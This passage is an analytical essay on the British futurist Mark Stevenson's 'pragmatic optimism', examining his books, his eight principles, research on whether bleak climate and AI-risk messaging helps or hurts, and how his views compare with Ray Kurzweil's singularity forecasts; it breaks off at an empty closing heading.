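# Mark Stevenson's pragmatic optimism and the risks of technology

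## Who Mark Stevenson is and the debate he entered

Mark Stevenson (born 1971) is a British writer who advises companies, charities and governments on how technology and society are changing. He has also worked as a cryptography consultant, played bass in a rock band, performed stand-up comedy and co-founded a company that deals in removing carbon dioxide from the air. He calls himself a "reluctant futurist". Since his first book, *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011), he has argued for pragmatic optimism, the view that a better future is possible, but only if people work for it and test what works.

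That view puts him near two groups, one that expects technology to transform humanity for the better, perhaps within a lifetime, and another that studies how it could end or cripple civilisation. Stevenson began his research at an Oxford institute where the two groups overlapped. He has said little in public about advanced artificial intelligence, which worries and excites both groups, so anyone placing him in the argument over AI has to do so largely by comparison.

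### From cryptography to comedy

Stevenson grew up in a Staffordshire village and wanted to be a musician. His father, an accounts clerk, persuaded him to study computing and business at the University of Salford instead, and he earned a first-class degree while playing in bands. In London he sold his technical knowledge to pay for his guitars. He told Metcalf in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar* that he would discuss cryptography with heads of security at the European Central Bank in Frankfurt, then fly off to play a gig.

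Stevenson's band, Clear, split up in 2004. He has given two accounts of how his day job ended. He told Metcalf that a "soulless" corporate employer fired him by mutual consent. In Forces of Geek's *A Conversation with Mark Stevenson*, an interview from around the launch of his first book, he said he had set up an IT marketing agency and found that he hated it. Both accounts may be true, whether of one job or two. In the same interview, he told a story about a man at Microsoft who admitted that he did not understand his own presentation and thought he would lose his job if he made it understandable.

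Stevenson took two worries away from that period. People were not engaging with new knowledge that would change their lives, and public talk about the future had become so gloomy that it might help make the predictions come true. He did stand-up to learn how to talk to anyone, and told jokes about Einstein to his first audience, thirty hard-drinking East Londoners. He also set up two companies, Flow Associates, which advises cultural bodies on learning, and ReAgency, which promotes science communication. Then a neighbour who was a literary agent encouraged him to write at length. His models were Bill Bryson and Michael Palin, travel writers who take readers through unfamiliar places by being good company.

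### The optimist's tour

*An Optimist's Tour of the Future* came out in Britain in January 2011 and in the United States a month later. According to Earthbound Report's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future, by Mark Stevenson* (2011), the book's premise came from a newspaper story suggesting that Stevenson had a good chance of living to a hundred. He wanted to know what those extra decades might contain. By his own count, reproduced in Lewis's *The optimism of Mark Stevenson* (2011), he travelled more than 60,000 miles across four continents and spoke to more than thirty "geniuses", four robots and two computers.

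Stevenson went first to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to discuss transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. He told Forces of Geek that he picked the subject because the debate around it was a "car-crash of science, technology, ethics and social policy". He wanted to disorient himself because he would learn the most by having to untangle the mess. Claims about thousand-year lifespans raised questions about genetics, and claims about merging with machines raised questions about robotics and AI, so he then visited people who worked in each field.

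The American edition has sixteen chapters in four parts, which Wellcome Collection's *An optimist's tour of the future* lists as Man, Machine, Mother Earth and Me. For the biological chapters, Stevenson talked to Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who thinks people could live to a thousand, and to the Harvard geneticist George Church. For the part on machines, he met the robot engineer Cynthia Breazeal, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, and he visited the Mojave spaceport, where private firms were building spacecraft.

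The environmental part, which Bryan Walker describes almost stop by stop in CleanTechies' *An Optimist's Tour of the Future*, begins with the climate scientist Wally Broecker. He expected people to burn the world's fossil fuels despite any warnings, so he backed his colleague Klaus Lackner's machine for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Stevenson then visited an American factory that printed solar cells on rolls of plastic; they produced less power than silicon cells but cost much less. In New Zealand he saw one company make charcoal that locks up carbon and another harvest algae from sewage ponds. Australian farmers showed him how changes in grazing had helped their land through drought. The part ends in the Maldives, where he attended President Mohamed Nasheed's underwater cabinet meeting, a stunt to publicise the threat of rising seas to the country. In the closing chapters he tries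 to make sense of what he has seen, with help from Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a merger between humans and machines.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book. The Marginalian's reviewer wondered in *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) whether it might be a generation's equivalent of Bryson's *A Short History of Nearly Everything*. The most common complaint was about the jokes. Marek Kohn wrote in the *Financial Times* that "trivialities get in the way of the important details". Kelly (2011), the *Scotsman*'s critic, thought the book's conceit neat but objected to its "inappropriate, wise-cracking levity" in *Book Review of An Optimist's Tour of the Future*. The publisher's page for the book, Profile Books' *An Optimist's Tour of the Future*, quotes praise from both newspapers.

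The complaint concerns more than style, because Stevenson has a theory of what jokes do. He told Metcalf that people laugh most at what is truest, and that they cannot deny something once they have laughed at it. This overstates what laughter shows, since people also laugh at things that are false. He also gave a more modest and more convincing reason, that a funny book reaches people who would never open a science magazine, and he said many such readers had written to him.

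Reviewers also disagreed about how sceptical he had been. *Chemistry World* said approvingly that he never meets an idea with scepticism. Walker was at first put off by the book's talk of endless lifespans, but came to see its optimism as cautious and mixed with plenty of doubt. Walker's reading fits the contents better, since Stevenson voices his own doubts about extreme longevity, and even the *Chemistry World* review mentions his warnings that people will misuse the new tools. Stevenson complained to Lloyd (2011) that some reviewers had portrayed him as wearing rose-coloured spectacles while others dwelt on his discussion of disaster, and that people had taken what they wanted from the book.

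Earthbound Report raised the most far-reaching objection. Its reviewer enjoyed the book but could not care about space travel while a billion people lacked running water, and thought Stevenson had framed the future around an individual "me" when the things that mattered were collective. The reviewer argued that technology always operates within culture and politics, and that beliefs will make the biggest difference to the future. The reviewer's favourite chapter was about Australian farms, where the innovation was to move livestock the way wild herds move.

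### From inventions to institutions

In the month the book appeared, Stevenson told Lloyd that he had lost faith in governments' ability to respond to change quickly or intelligently enough, and that institutions needed innovation as much as laboratories did. By the end of 2011, his biography for the Austrian festival Elevate listed him as a founding member of the League of Pragmatic Optimists.

Ecohustler's *The League of Pragmatic Optimists* describes the League as a planned network of city chapters whose members would meet regularly, find collaborators and start projects, a process its organisers called "engineered serendipity". They adopted eight principles, which favour evidence over opinion and doing over talking. They also had one loosely enforced rule, that members had to add a task to a to-do list before leaving a meeting and cross at least one task off the list to attend the next.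 The organisers wanted a chapter in every city and major town in the world, but the chapters in New York, Sydney, Singapore and elsewhere were still only "ready to be set up".

For his second book, *We Do Things Differently*, published in January 2017, Stevenson set a stricter test for inclusion. Christchurch City Libraries' *We do things differently* quotes him as saying that the innovators had to be "succeeding right now in the real world" and that he had to be able to see the innovation working. Some examples in the first book would have struggled to meet that test. Lackner, for instance, still needed $20 million to build a commercial prototype of his machine.

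The cases changed in character too. Stevenson listed them in an interview with the agency that books his talks, London Speaker Bureau's *Mark Stevenson*:

- In Brazil, citizens decide together how to spend part of the government's money.
- Researchers in India run an open, crowd-sourced search for new drugs, at under $20 million a drug by his figures, against $2.6 billion for the conventional route.
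- The Austrian town of Güssing powers itself from renewable sources. He says that it cut its carbon emissions by two-thirds and halved the price of its energy.
- A school in Lincoln went, in his telling, from the worst in the country to the best in two years without replacing any staff.

These numbers come from Stevenson, in an interview meant to promote him and the book, and the claim about the school in particular needs support from a league table. But his choice of cases shows where his interest had gone. Several of them involve no new machine, only a change in who made the decisions or who could see the information.

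He also had an explanation for why such things stay rare. People in established systems resist change because a better system threatens their salaries and skills, and because they can all point to some good they are doing. An energy company can say it fuels society, and an agrochemical company can say it feeds the world. He found that the people who succeeded mostly came from outside the field they changed. This account answers much of Earthbound Report's objection, though nothing suggests he had the review in mind.

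### Climate, carbon and a podcast

Climate had taken up five of the sixteen chapters in Stevenson's first book, so the last turn in his career narrowed interests he already had. Salzburg Global's *Mark Stevenson* lists clients and posts including the Virgin Earth Challenge (Richard Branson's prize for removing greenhouse gases), the mobile operators' association GSMA, and a spell as futurist in residence at the National Theatre of Scotland. He has also advised Médecins Sans Frontières, and he has advised the UK Ministry of Defence on peace, national security and climate change. He is an ambassador for the environmental law charity ClientEarth.

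In 2022 he founded CUR8 with Marta Krupinska, an entrepreneur from financial technology, and Gabrielle Walker, a climate scientist and former *Nature* editor. CUR8 sells carbon removals, meaning carbon dioxide that a supplier has taken out of the air and stored for decades or longer, whereas an ordinary carbon offset pays somebody else to emit less. According to The Next Web's *Inside CUR8's mission to scale carbon removals and help save the planet* (2023), the company vets suppliers on more than a hundred data points and combines their methods in one portfolio, including direct capture by machine, crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers, and carbon stored in soil. In 2023 it charged £150 a tonne. Walker put the market for long-lasting removals at a few hundred thousand tonnes a year and the need by 2050 at 10 to 15 billion, so the industry would have to grow tens of thousands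 of times over.

Preqin's *Cur8 Earth Limited* lists Stevenson as Chief Impact Officer and records a further investment in February 2026. Decarbonfuse's *CUR8 Raises Seed Round Led By Airbus Ventures* named four board members at an earlier funding round, and Stevenson was not among them. Through the company, he has returned to Lackner's idea of 2011, now with a professional interest in its success, which is relevant to weighing what he currently says about carbon removal.

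Stevenson's comedy continues in a podcast, Keep It Light Media's *Jon Richardson and the Futurenauts* (2020), in which he and the sustainability writer Ed Gillespie help the comedian Jon Richardson find some hope in the future. It has run to more than seventy episodes. The sixth series began in November 2025 after a long break. Moon FM (2026) lists nine episodes from that series up to June 2026, with guests including former BP employees on life after oil, a barrister on the future of juries and a campaigner who wants to make the destruction of ecosystems an international crime. None of the nine had AI as its announced subject.

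### The two camps

Many of the optimists in the debate Stevenson encountered at the start of his tour were transhumanists, who want humans to gain new capacities. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, calls that desire as ancient as the species, but the belief that genetics, nanotechnology and computing might soon satisfy it was new. Some transhumanists, most famously Kurzweil, also expected the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A person can hold one belief without the other, for example by wanting medicine to defeat ageing without thinking that computers are about to overtake us.

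Researchers in the other camp sort disasters by how far people could recover from them. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A global tyranny that could never be overthrown might count as existential even if it killed nobody, because it would drastically limit what humanity could become.

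Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, belonged to both camps. He had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, as Sorgner notes in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, and he wrote an essay explaining why he would like to become posthuman. The two views are compatible because both camps start from the premise that technology may become powerful enough to remake the human condition, and anyone who believes this has reason to be both excited and frightened.

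Stevenson accepted much of the premise. He told Lloyd that what struck him most on his travels was how powerful the new tools could be when combined, and he expected some of them to kill people by accident. He would not forecast the outcome, but he claimed that the future could be better and that people would have to fight for it.

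## What pragmatic optimism claims and whether the argument holds

Stevenson thinks that if people hear only that the future will be bad, they stop looking for ways to make it good, and the bad future arrives because nobody tried for a better one. He made this case for optimism in an essay for *Positive News* and in interviews around the launch of his first book, and he drew up eight rules for people who wanted to act on it.

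### From a gloomy story to a better one

Stevenson's argument begins with how people talk about the future. He told Forces of Geek that in public debate and the media it had become "at best, a damage limitation exercise". In *Who owns the story of our future?*, he parodied the story he had heard since birth: things were better in the old days, your job is at risk, you can't trust the neighbours and you are alone. The parody ends "Vote for me. Buy my paper", so he evidently suspected that gloom survives partly because it helps the people who spread it.

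The argument depends mostly on the next step, Stevenson's fear that the gloomy assumption could become a "fait accompli". He never explained in detail how this would happen, but the essay implies that people who don't know a better outcome is available are unlikely to bring it about.

He then tried to show that better outcomes are available. His favourite example was a petrol station that would make its own fuel. Lackner's machine would supply carbon dioxide from the air, and bacteria developed by the American company Joule Unlimited would turn it into petrol. He also praised Allan Savory, who promoted herd-like grazing as a way to draw more carbon into the soil. Stevenson had seen this kind of grazing in Australia. He concluded that people should stop betting only on how the world will end and start "betting on all possible futures, including the good ones". In remarks quoted by The Marginalian,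 he said readers could feel as cheerful or as gloomy as they liked, provided they knew all the options.

This is a modest conclusion. Stevenson opens the essay with a list of possible catastrophes and writes, "I'm not saying the future will be better". The problem is how he uses the word "exist". He wrote that the technologies for his petrol station "exist today", but he told Forces of Geek that turning airborne carbon into fuel would take a couple of technology generations to become cheaper than fossil fuels. For Savory's method, he cited a prize that rewards "significant potential", not a measurement of carbon in soil. An option that works in a laboratory gives people a reason to invest in it, but doesn't yet let them choose between two futures.

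Stevenson was also too critical of damage limitation. A town that builds a sea wall expects trouble and acts anyway. His argument works against fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will matter, which he criticized alongside damage limitation. But if people expect the worst and work hard to prevent it, he can say only that they may be overlooking something better than prevention.

### The eight principles

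Stevenson published his rules in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the blogger David Kanigan posted a shortened version in *You are what you do. Get on with it*. The rules depend on one idea, that people should judge their worth by what they create and not by what they own.

1. Be unashamedly ambitious about how good things could be, whatever the cynics say.
2. Work on something bigger than yourself.
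3. Share your ideas instead of protecting them, or, as he puts it, let them "go out dating". The League's own list has "engineer serendipity" here, which turns the same thought into a reason to hold meetings.
4. Accept mistakes, because not trying is the irresponsible choice.
5. Judge yourself by what you do, and not by what you would do with more time or a nicer boss.
6. Be like an engineer and follow the evidence.
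7. Expect to lose nine battles out of ten.
8. Kick out cynicism, which he compares to smoking: it looks cool, but it is bad for you and for everyone around you.

The first five principles are mostly advice on how to live, though they rest on some loose assumptions, such as that an inventor gains more from sharing an idea than from patenting it. Stevenson gave a talk on the principles in April 2014 at the Sunday Assembly, a secular congregation in London, which then republished his short essays on them. The bluntest is the one on conduct, *How To Be A Successful Optimist. Principle No. 4*. In it, he argues that people who come across as grumpy and obstructive are that way, as far as the rest of the world can tell, though many of them believe they are kind and public-spirited underneath and held back by circumstances.

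The last three principles contain claims that could be false. For the sixth, Stevenson argued that everyone cherry-picks evidence, including the people who invite him to denounce religion at his talks, and that science succeeds because its methods limit this. He argued that bridges get better because engineers build them from evidence, and that politics has got worse, "as I'm sure you've noticed", because politicians start from ideology. An appeal to what readers have noticed is thin support for a historical claim, particularly in an essay about evidence. The comparison also leaves out what makes politics hard. Engineers can usually agree on what a bridge is for, but politicians have to decide whether to build it, who pays and whose house is demolished to make room.

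In *How To Be A Successful Optimist. Principle No. 7*, Stevenson imagines a project as a game of ten rounds. In the first round, nine people in ten think you are naive or mad, and the task is to win over one of the ten. In the second, your first convert helps you win over one of the remaining nine. Things start to go your way only around round five. Stevenson used to give up in the first round because he mistook it for the whole game, but he now counts rejections to work out how far along he is.

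This is sensible advice for someone with a good idea, but someone with a bad idea will also be rejected nine times in ten and will take that as proof of being in round one. The scheme does include a test, since rejections should become less frequent. But Stevenson doesn't say how long a person should wait for that before giving up, so following the seventh principle can undermine the sixth.

The Malaysian radio station BFM still described these as the principles the League lived by when it introduced an interview with Stevenson, *The 8 Principles of Pragmatic Optimism* (2016).

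### Why cynics beat wishful thinkers

Stevenson seems harsher on cynics in his eighth principle than he is elsewhere. When Forces of Geek asked whether he was just a wishful-thinking idiot, he said wishful thinkers were "even less use to us than cynics". In his view, wishful thinkers hope for the best and deny there is a problem, a mixture he calls apathy. He thinks cynics at least present a challenge, and he prefers to see them as "critical friends".

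The ranking follows from the value he places on getting something built. A cynic who says that a machine will cost too much tells its inventor what to fix, but a wishful thinker who says that somebody will sort it out doesn't. The eighth principle is compatible with this if it is about one's own attitude and the remark about critical friends is about other people's. But he also says that cynicism harms everyone nearby, which is an odd description of a friend's contribution. He would have done better to separate the sceptic, who has a specific objection, from the cynic, who thinks everything is too hard.

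### "Possibilistic"

In November 2019 Stevenson told Metcalf that he considered himself "possibilistic" rather than optimistic, and explained the word using the film title *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The good, he said, is the sustainable solutions that already exist. The bad is what happens if people preserve the status quo instead of using them, which would be "end-of-civilization bad". The ugly is the "bloodbath" of the transition from the status quo to those solutions.

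Most of this clarifies what he had said before. He had already refused to promise a better future in the essay, and "possibilistic" is a more accurate name for that position. But he did give up a claim about the odds. In 2011 he called himself "essentially optimistic" and thought it "very likely" that the new tools would save many more people than they killed, whereas "possibilistic" doesn't imply that a good outcome is likely. The ugly part is also new. Stevenson had earlier written as if the main obstacle were ignorance of the options, but he later expected a fight even after people knew about them.

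He had also started warning of the end of civilisation, though he had once objected to talk of the world's end. He did, however, offer a way out.

### What kind of techno-optimist he is

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines optimism as a stance, meaning a set of beliefs that a person is committed to over time. The optimist's stance is that the good does or will prevail over the bad, and techno-optimists add that technology plays a key role in this. Versions differ in how far the good prevails, how sure the optimist is and how much technology contributes. The first three columns below show Danaher's strong, moderate and weak forms, and the last applies his scheme to Stevenson.

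| | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Stevenson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the good prevails | By a long distance | By a moderate distance | Marginally | Potentially by a long distance |
| How sure | Certain | More likely than not | Possible | Possible |
| Role of technology | Necessary and sufficient | Important | Important but not decisive | Important but not decisive |

Danaher allows people to mix the columns, and Stevenson does. In the essay, he calls the available future "off-the-charts better", which is as strong as anything a transhumanist might say, but he claims only that it is possible. He told Forces of Geek that technology is "a dumb tool, it's how you use it that matters". Danaher also treats technology mainly as a set of tools, though he allows that robotics and AI may be better thought of as replacements for human agency.

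It is disputable whether someone who believes only that a better future is possible counts as an optimist. Danaher follows the philosopher Stewart Sutherland in calling this a weakened but genuine form of optimism, because even a possibility gives people some reason to hope and to act. But Danaher doesn't think improvement alone justifies optimism. If life is bad overall, giving everybody an extra ice cream each week would improve it without giving anyone grounds for optimism. Stevenson nearly always speaks of a "better" future, so by Danaher's standard he needs to explain how much better it must be, and by which values.

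Danaher thinks the most serious objection to optimism about the future is that nobody can know enough to justify it. Forecasts of technology more than a few years ahead are unreliable, so confidence in them resembles faith. He replies with a modest optimism based on human agency, which consists of four claims. First, it is reasonable to believe that technology could help the good to prevail. Second, whether it does depends partly on what people do together, including the goals they choose and the institutions they build. Third, believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act in ways that bring success. Fourth, they should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it.

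This is very close to pragmatic optimism. The third claim is the reverse of Stevenson's "fait accompli", since if despair can be self-fulfilling, so can confidence. Danaher, who adapts the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's theory of optimism, also repeats her warning that the wrong kind of optimist believes all will be well and sits back, as Stevenson's wishful thinker does.

Both men need the third claim, but Danaher's evidence for it comes from individuals, and the step from personal to collective confidence needs its own evidence. He cites studies in which people who idealised their partners had better relationships, and in which HIV and breast cancer patients who believed they could do well tended to have better outcomes. A patient who feels hopeful may take better care of herself and benefit from it, but a citizen who feels hopeful about the climate bears the whole burden of her effort and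 gets almost none of the benefit. She might reasonably decide that if things are going well, other people can manage without her.

### Do bleak stories do harm?

The largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One message used "doom and gloom" to stir up negative emotions. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share climate information on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

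Of the eleven messages, the gloomy one increased people's willingness to share information the most, by 12.1% over the control group. But it also reduced the number of trees they planted, and it lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was weak or moderate. Gloom therefore encouraged the easier action but discouraged the one that took more effort, which is roughly what Stevenson would predict.

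The comparison with hopeful messages supports his argument less. None of the eleven treatments increased tree planting. Writing a letter to a child about one's efforts to protect the planet raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, but it reduced planting too. The treatments that reduced planting also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five treatments increased planting. These did not include the gloomy message or the one about the power of collective action.

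A later American experiment directly compared bleak and hopeful pictures of the future. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 adults. Some participants imagined a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and others imagined a good future that it could bring about. In each case, the future happened either to them or to a fictional character. Imagining oneself in the preventable bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise, and also raised fear and anger. Neither version of the good future had a significant effect on intentions. Making a detailed plan for a specific action did raise them, which fits Stevenson's principles much better than it fits his essay. These results concern intentions, though, and the 63-country experiment shows how easily people's intentions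 can differ from their effort.

The best-known experiments on AI tested a different harm. Critics say warnings about human extinction distract people from problems AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

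The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether such narratives distract the institutions that set agendas and distribute funding.

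Distraction is also different from despair. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people judged the risks, and someone can rate every risk highly and still conclude that there is no point in doing anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tried out campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children were the strongest. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages win. The result is still awkward for Stevenson, because losing a job and seeing a child come to harm are not cheerful subjects. The strong themes seem to differ from the weak one in being closer to people's own lives.

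These experiments don't settle Stevenson's claim, which is about a whole culture over many years. The climate messages took about five minutes, and the researchers measured their effects straight afterwards. The control groups had already been exposed to whatever gloomy news the newspapers print, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding a little more. The researchers also didn't follow the inventors, mayors and farmers Stevenson's argument depends on to see whether hearing about a working alternative led them to copy it. The evidence fits a narrow rule that a frightening story works better when people can see how to prevent the outcome, and Stevenson was telling that kind of story by 2019. It does not support a general rule that bleak stories paralyse people.

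### Beliefs, politics and inventions

Jeremy Williams, the Earthbound Report reviewer, thought beliefs would matter more than inventions. He cited North Korea, American arguments over stem cells and British arguments over genetically modified food as cases where politics and culture decided what became of a technology. He also doubted that everything possible was desirable, and suspected that Donald Trump would be first in the queue if anyone found a way to live forever.

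Danaher accepts much of this objection. He argues that a society needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn the chosen ones into things that change how people live. Neither markets, which select for profit, nor elections, which select for popularity, reliably select good ideas. He adds that ideas and institutions are not enough either. Leonardo, for example, sketched a helicopter that could not have flown.

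Stevenson's second book moved in the same direction. Its website opens with "Our systems are failing" and names the systems as education, healthcare, government, food and energy. When Brazilian citizens decide together how to spend public money, they use a new method of selecting ideas, which Stevenson treats as an invention that other cities could copy. This is a good answer to the charge that he ignores politics.

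It is a less complete answer about beliefs. A participatory budget changes who decides, but the result still depends on what those people want, and Williams had in mind that they would want less inequality, more democracy and simpler lives. Stevenson can fairly reply that his own argument started from a belief, since he thinks people's assumptions about the future help to determine it. But the belief he cares about is that things can get better, while Williams was asking what "better" means, which the eight principles don't define.

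Because the second book is limited to successes, it also cannot show how many other towns tried what Güssing did and failed. A mayor deciding whether to copy Güssing would want to know that.

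## Singularity enthusiasts: what Stevenson shares with them and where he stops

Stevenson thinks a better future will come only if enough mayors, farmers and inventors decide to build it, while the future Ray Kurzweil predicts depends much less on people's decisions. Kurzweil, an American inventor who pioneered software for reading printed text and later became an "AI visionary" at Google, thinks the falling cost of computing will bring the singularity in 2045. Stevenson accepts a surprising amount of the reasoning behind that date.

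### The straight line

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview about his latest book, he put the figure at 0.000007 in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count. The points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number by the same amount. His figures imply about 54 doublings over the 81 years he says the graph covers, or one every 18 months.

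The rate of improvement in computing also barely changed as engineers went from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Any single technology runs into limits, but so far another has always replaced it.

Kurzweil has a track record too. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do. By his account, about a thousand people then came to a conference at Stanford to discuss it, and their average estimate was a hundred years. In 2024 he still predicted 2029, and by then other people were calling him too cautious.

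Kurzweil's argument can hold even if his figures are far off. He told Science Friday that computing per dollar had improved 75 quadrillion times since 1939, though his own two figures give about 19 quadrillion. *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (Honigmann, 2024), a review of his book, puts the current figure at 48 billion calculations per dollar, about a third of his. At this rate of growth, a fourfold error amounts to two doublings, or three years. If matching a human took a thousand times more computation than he thinks, the date would come only 15 years later.

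The step from computing to intelligence is weaker. Kurzweil sets the threshold for human ability at about a trillion calculations per second. By his figures, ten dollars' worth of hardware could already do that in 2024, so he presumably meant a trillion per dollar, which the line reaches in about 2028. But intelligence also requires the right methods, which the graph doesn't measure. Cheaper computing does make it easier to search for them, which may be why his forecast has held up better than the Stanford audience's.

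### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains wirelessly to the cloud, so that new thoughts appear without anyone typing. He argues that the skull limits the size of the brain, while the cloud keeps growing. When people tell him they would never do it, he replies that 20 years ago they didn't expect to carry a phone everywhere.

He also thinks medical progress already adds about four months to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. He expects the gain to reach a full year between 2029 and 2035, so that remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. He calls this "longevity escape velocity" and admits that it wouldn't protect anyone from an accident.

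For this to happen, medicine has to speed up as computing did, and one of his own examples shows why it might not. He told Science Friday that Moderna had used AI and simulated trials to settle on its covid vaccine in two days. The company then spent most of 2020 testing the vaccine on people, because a simulation couldn't establish that it was safe and effective. A drug meant to add thirty years to people's lives would take far longer to test.

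Kurzweil acknowledges the dangers. Honigmann reports that the book's penultimate chapter covers nuclear war, new biochemical threats, rogue AI and "grey goo", the fear that nanotechnology could reduce the world to sludge. Kurzweil calls himself "cautiously optimistic" because he thinks AI will make such problems easier to solve. He told Science Friday that researchers had met to draw up guidelines for AI, as biologists had for biotechnology, and that companies had a strong motive to avoid harm because they would be liable for it. But liability is a poor deterrent against a disaster too big for any company to pay for. Kurzweil also said that developers put more effort into avoiding problems than into making the new technology, though he offered no evidence.

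Honigmann's main complaint is that Kurzweil is "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil wants people to share the powers of AI equally and thinks anyone who expects the rich to hoard the gains has misunderstood, but Honigmann questions whether Kurzweil knows how the rich behave.

### A robot with mood swings

Stevenson's first book begins with people who shared Kurzweil's hopes. Its opening chapter, "The world's most dangerous idea", is named after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's description of transhumanism. According to the publisher's summary, which Kurzweil's online library reproduced, the Oxford transhumanists "intend to live forever". Stevenson considered Aubrey de Grey's case for thousand-year lives but, according to Walker's review for CleanTechies, soon expressed doubts.

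The summary also mentions "a robot with mood swings" in Boston, where Stevenson went to meet Cynthia Breazeal. American Scientist (2003) describes her aim as a machine that could engage a person in many of the ways another human can. Her first step was Kismet, a humanoid robotic head she built as a doctoral student at MIT. Breazeal wanted to know whether people could get along with a machine, while Kurzweil asked when a machine would outthink them.

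The book also takes up Kurzweil's question. Walker reports that Stevenson gives reasons why humans are "likely to remain the most intelligent machines on the planet", but Walker doesn't list them. If the wording is Stevenson's, he concedes a good deal by calling humans machines, because anyone who regards people that way has no reason in principle to rule out a more intelligent machine and can doubt only that somebody will build one.

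### Sixteen per cent against a hundred

Stevenson was more willing to accept what Kurzweil says about the pace of change. One of the resolutions at the end of the book is to embrace the exponential because, in Walker's summary, information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology are accelerating so fast that nobody can tell what their future will look like. This idea covers most of the definition of the singularity but leaves out the superhuman machines.

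Stevenson also shares the enthusiasts' interest in how technologies combine. He complained to Forces of Geek that people imagine one thing changing at a time, as in science fiction where characters have laser weapons and spacecraft but medicine and the economy haven't changed.

Stevenson makes the point in his talks with failed forecasts. In *The future and what to do about it*, a set of slides for people in the investment business, he quotes Wilbur Wright predicting in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years. Another slide compares four predictions with what happened. In 2002 the prediction was growth of 16% a year, and by 2004 growth was 100%. The slide's text doesn't name the product, but the same numbers appear in the business book *Exponential Organizations*, which says they refer to mobile phones and come from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who had reviewed a decade of analysts'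 forecasts.

The comparison is misleading because the forecasts are for one year and the results, as the book gives them, are for two. Growth of 16% a year comes to 35% over two years, and a doubling in two years is growth of 41% a year. Here are all four on the same footing:

| Forecast made in | Forecast per year | Same forecast over two years | Claimed result over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
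| 2002 | 16% | 35% | 100% |
| 2004 | 14% | 30% | 100% |
| 2006 | 12% | 25% | 100% |
| 2008 | 10% | 21% | 100% |

The slide makes matters worse by saying that the last two doublings happened "by end of year".

The doublings are hard to reconcile with the number of phones in use. According to Mondaq's *Global mobile cellular growth outstrips landlines*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, counted one billion mobile subscriptions in 2002 and just over four billion at the end of 2008. Three doublings would have made eight billion, more than one for every person alive. Khosla may have counted something else, such as handsets sold, since the book refers to sales. But ClickZ's *Mobile Subscribers Increase Worldwide* reports that subscriptions grew by an average of 24% a year between 2000 and 2008, well above 16% but far below 100%.

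Stevenson is still right that experts guessed low. UMTSWorld reproduces a 2003 forecast that growth would slow from about 10% a year to 4%, with 1.68 billion subscribers in 2007. The actual number of subscriptions was 3.3 billion, according to Fox News' *Cell phone subscriptions to reach 4 billion by end of 2008* (2015). The forecast covered only 77 countries, but its figure for 2002 was slightly above the ITU's rounded world total, so the missing countries probably explain only part of the gap. Missing half the market is a serious error, and Stevenson could have honestly used it to make his point.

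Examples of overly timid forecasts don't show how often bold ones come true. *Exponential Organizations* recounts that in 1997, seven years into the project to sequence the human genome, researchers had finished 1% of it, and critics expected the rest to take centuries. Kurzweil said they were halfway there, because the amount sequenced was doubling every year and seven more doublings would finish the job. He was far closer than the critics, but seven more years would have meant 2004. The book says the project finished in 2001, by which time yearly doubling would have reached only 16%. The book also predicts that the price of sequencing a genome would fall from $1,000 to $100 by 2015, but that drop took years longer.

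Phones also show how exponential growth can end. ITU News' *A snapshot of the ICT market* (2008) reported 61 subscriptions for every hundred people, though some people held several and others shared one. A market like that can't double many more times. Kurzweil argues that computing is not near such a limit. His book estimates the most calculation that physics would allow a computer to do, and he told Science Friday that engineers are "very, very far from that".

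### All bets are off

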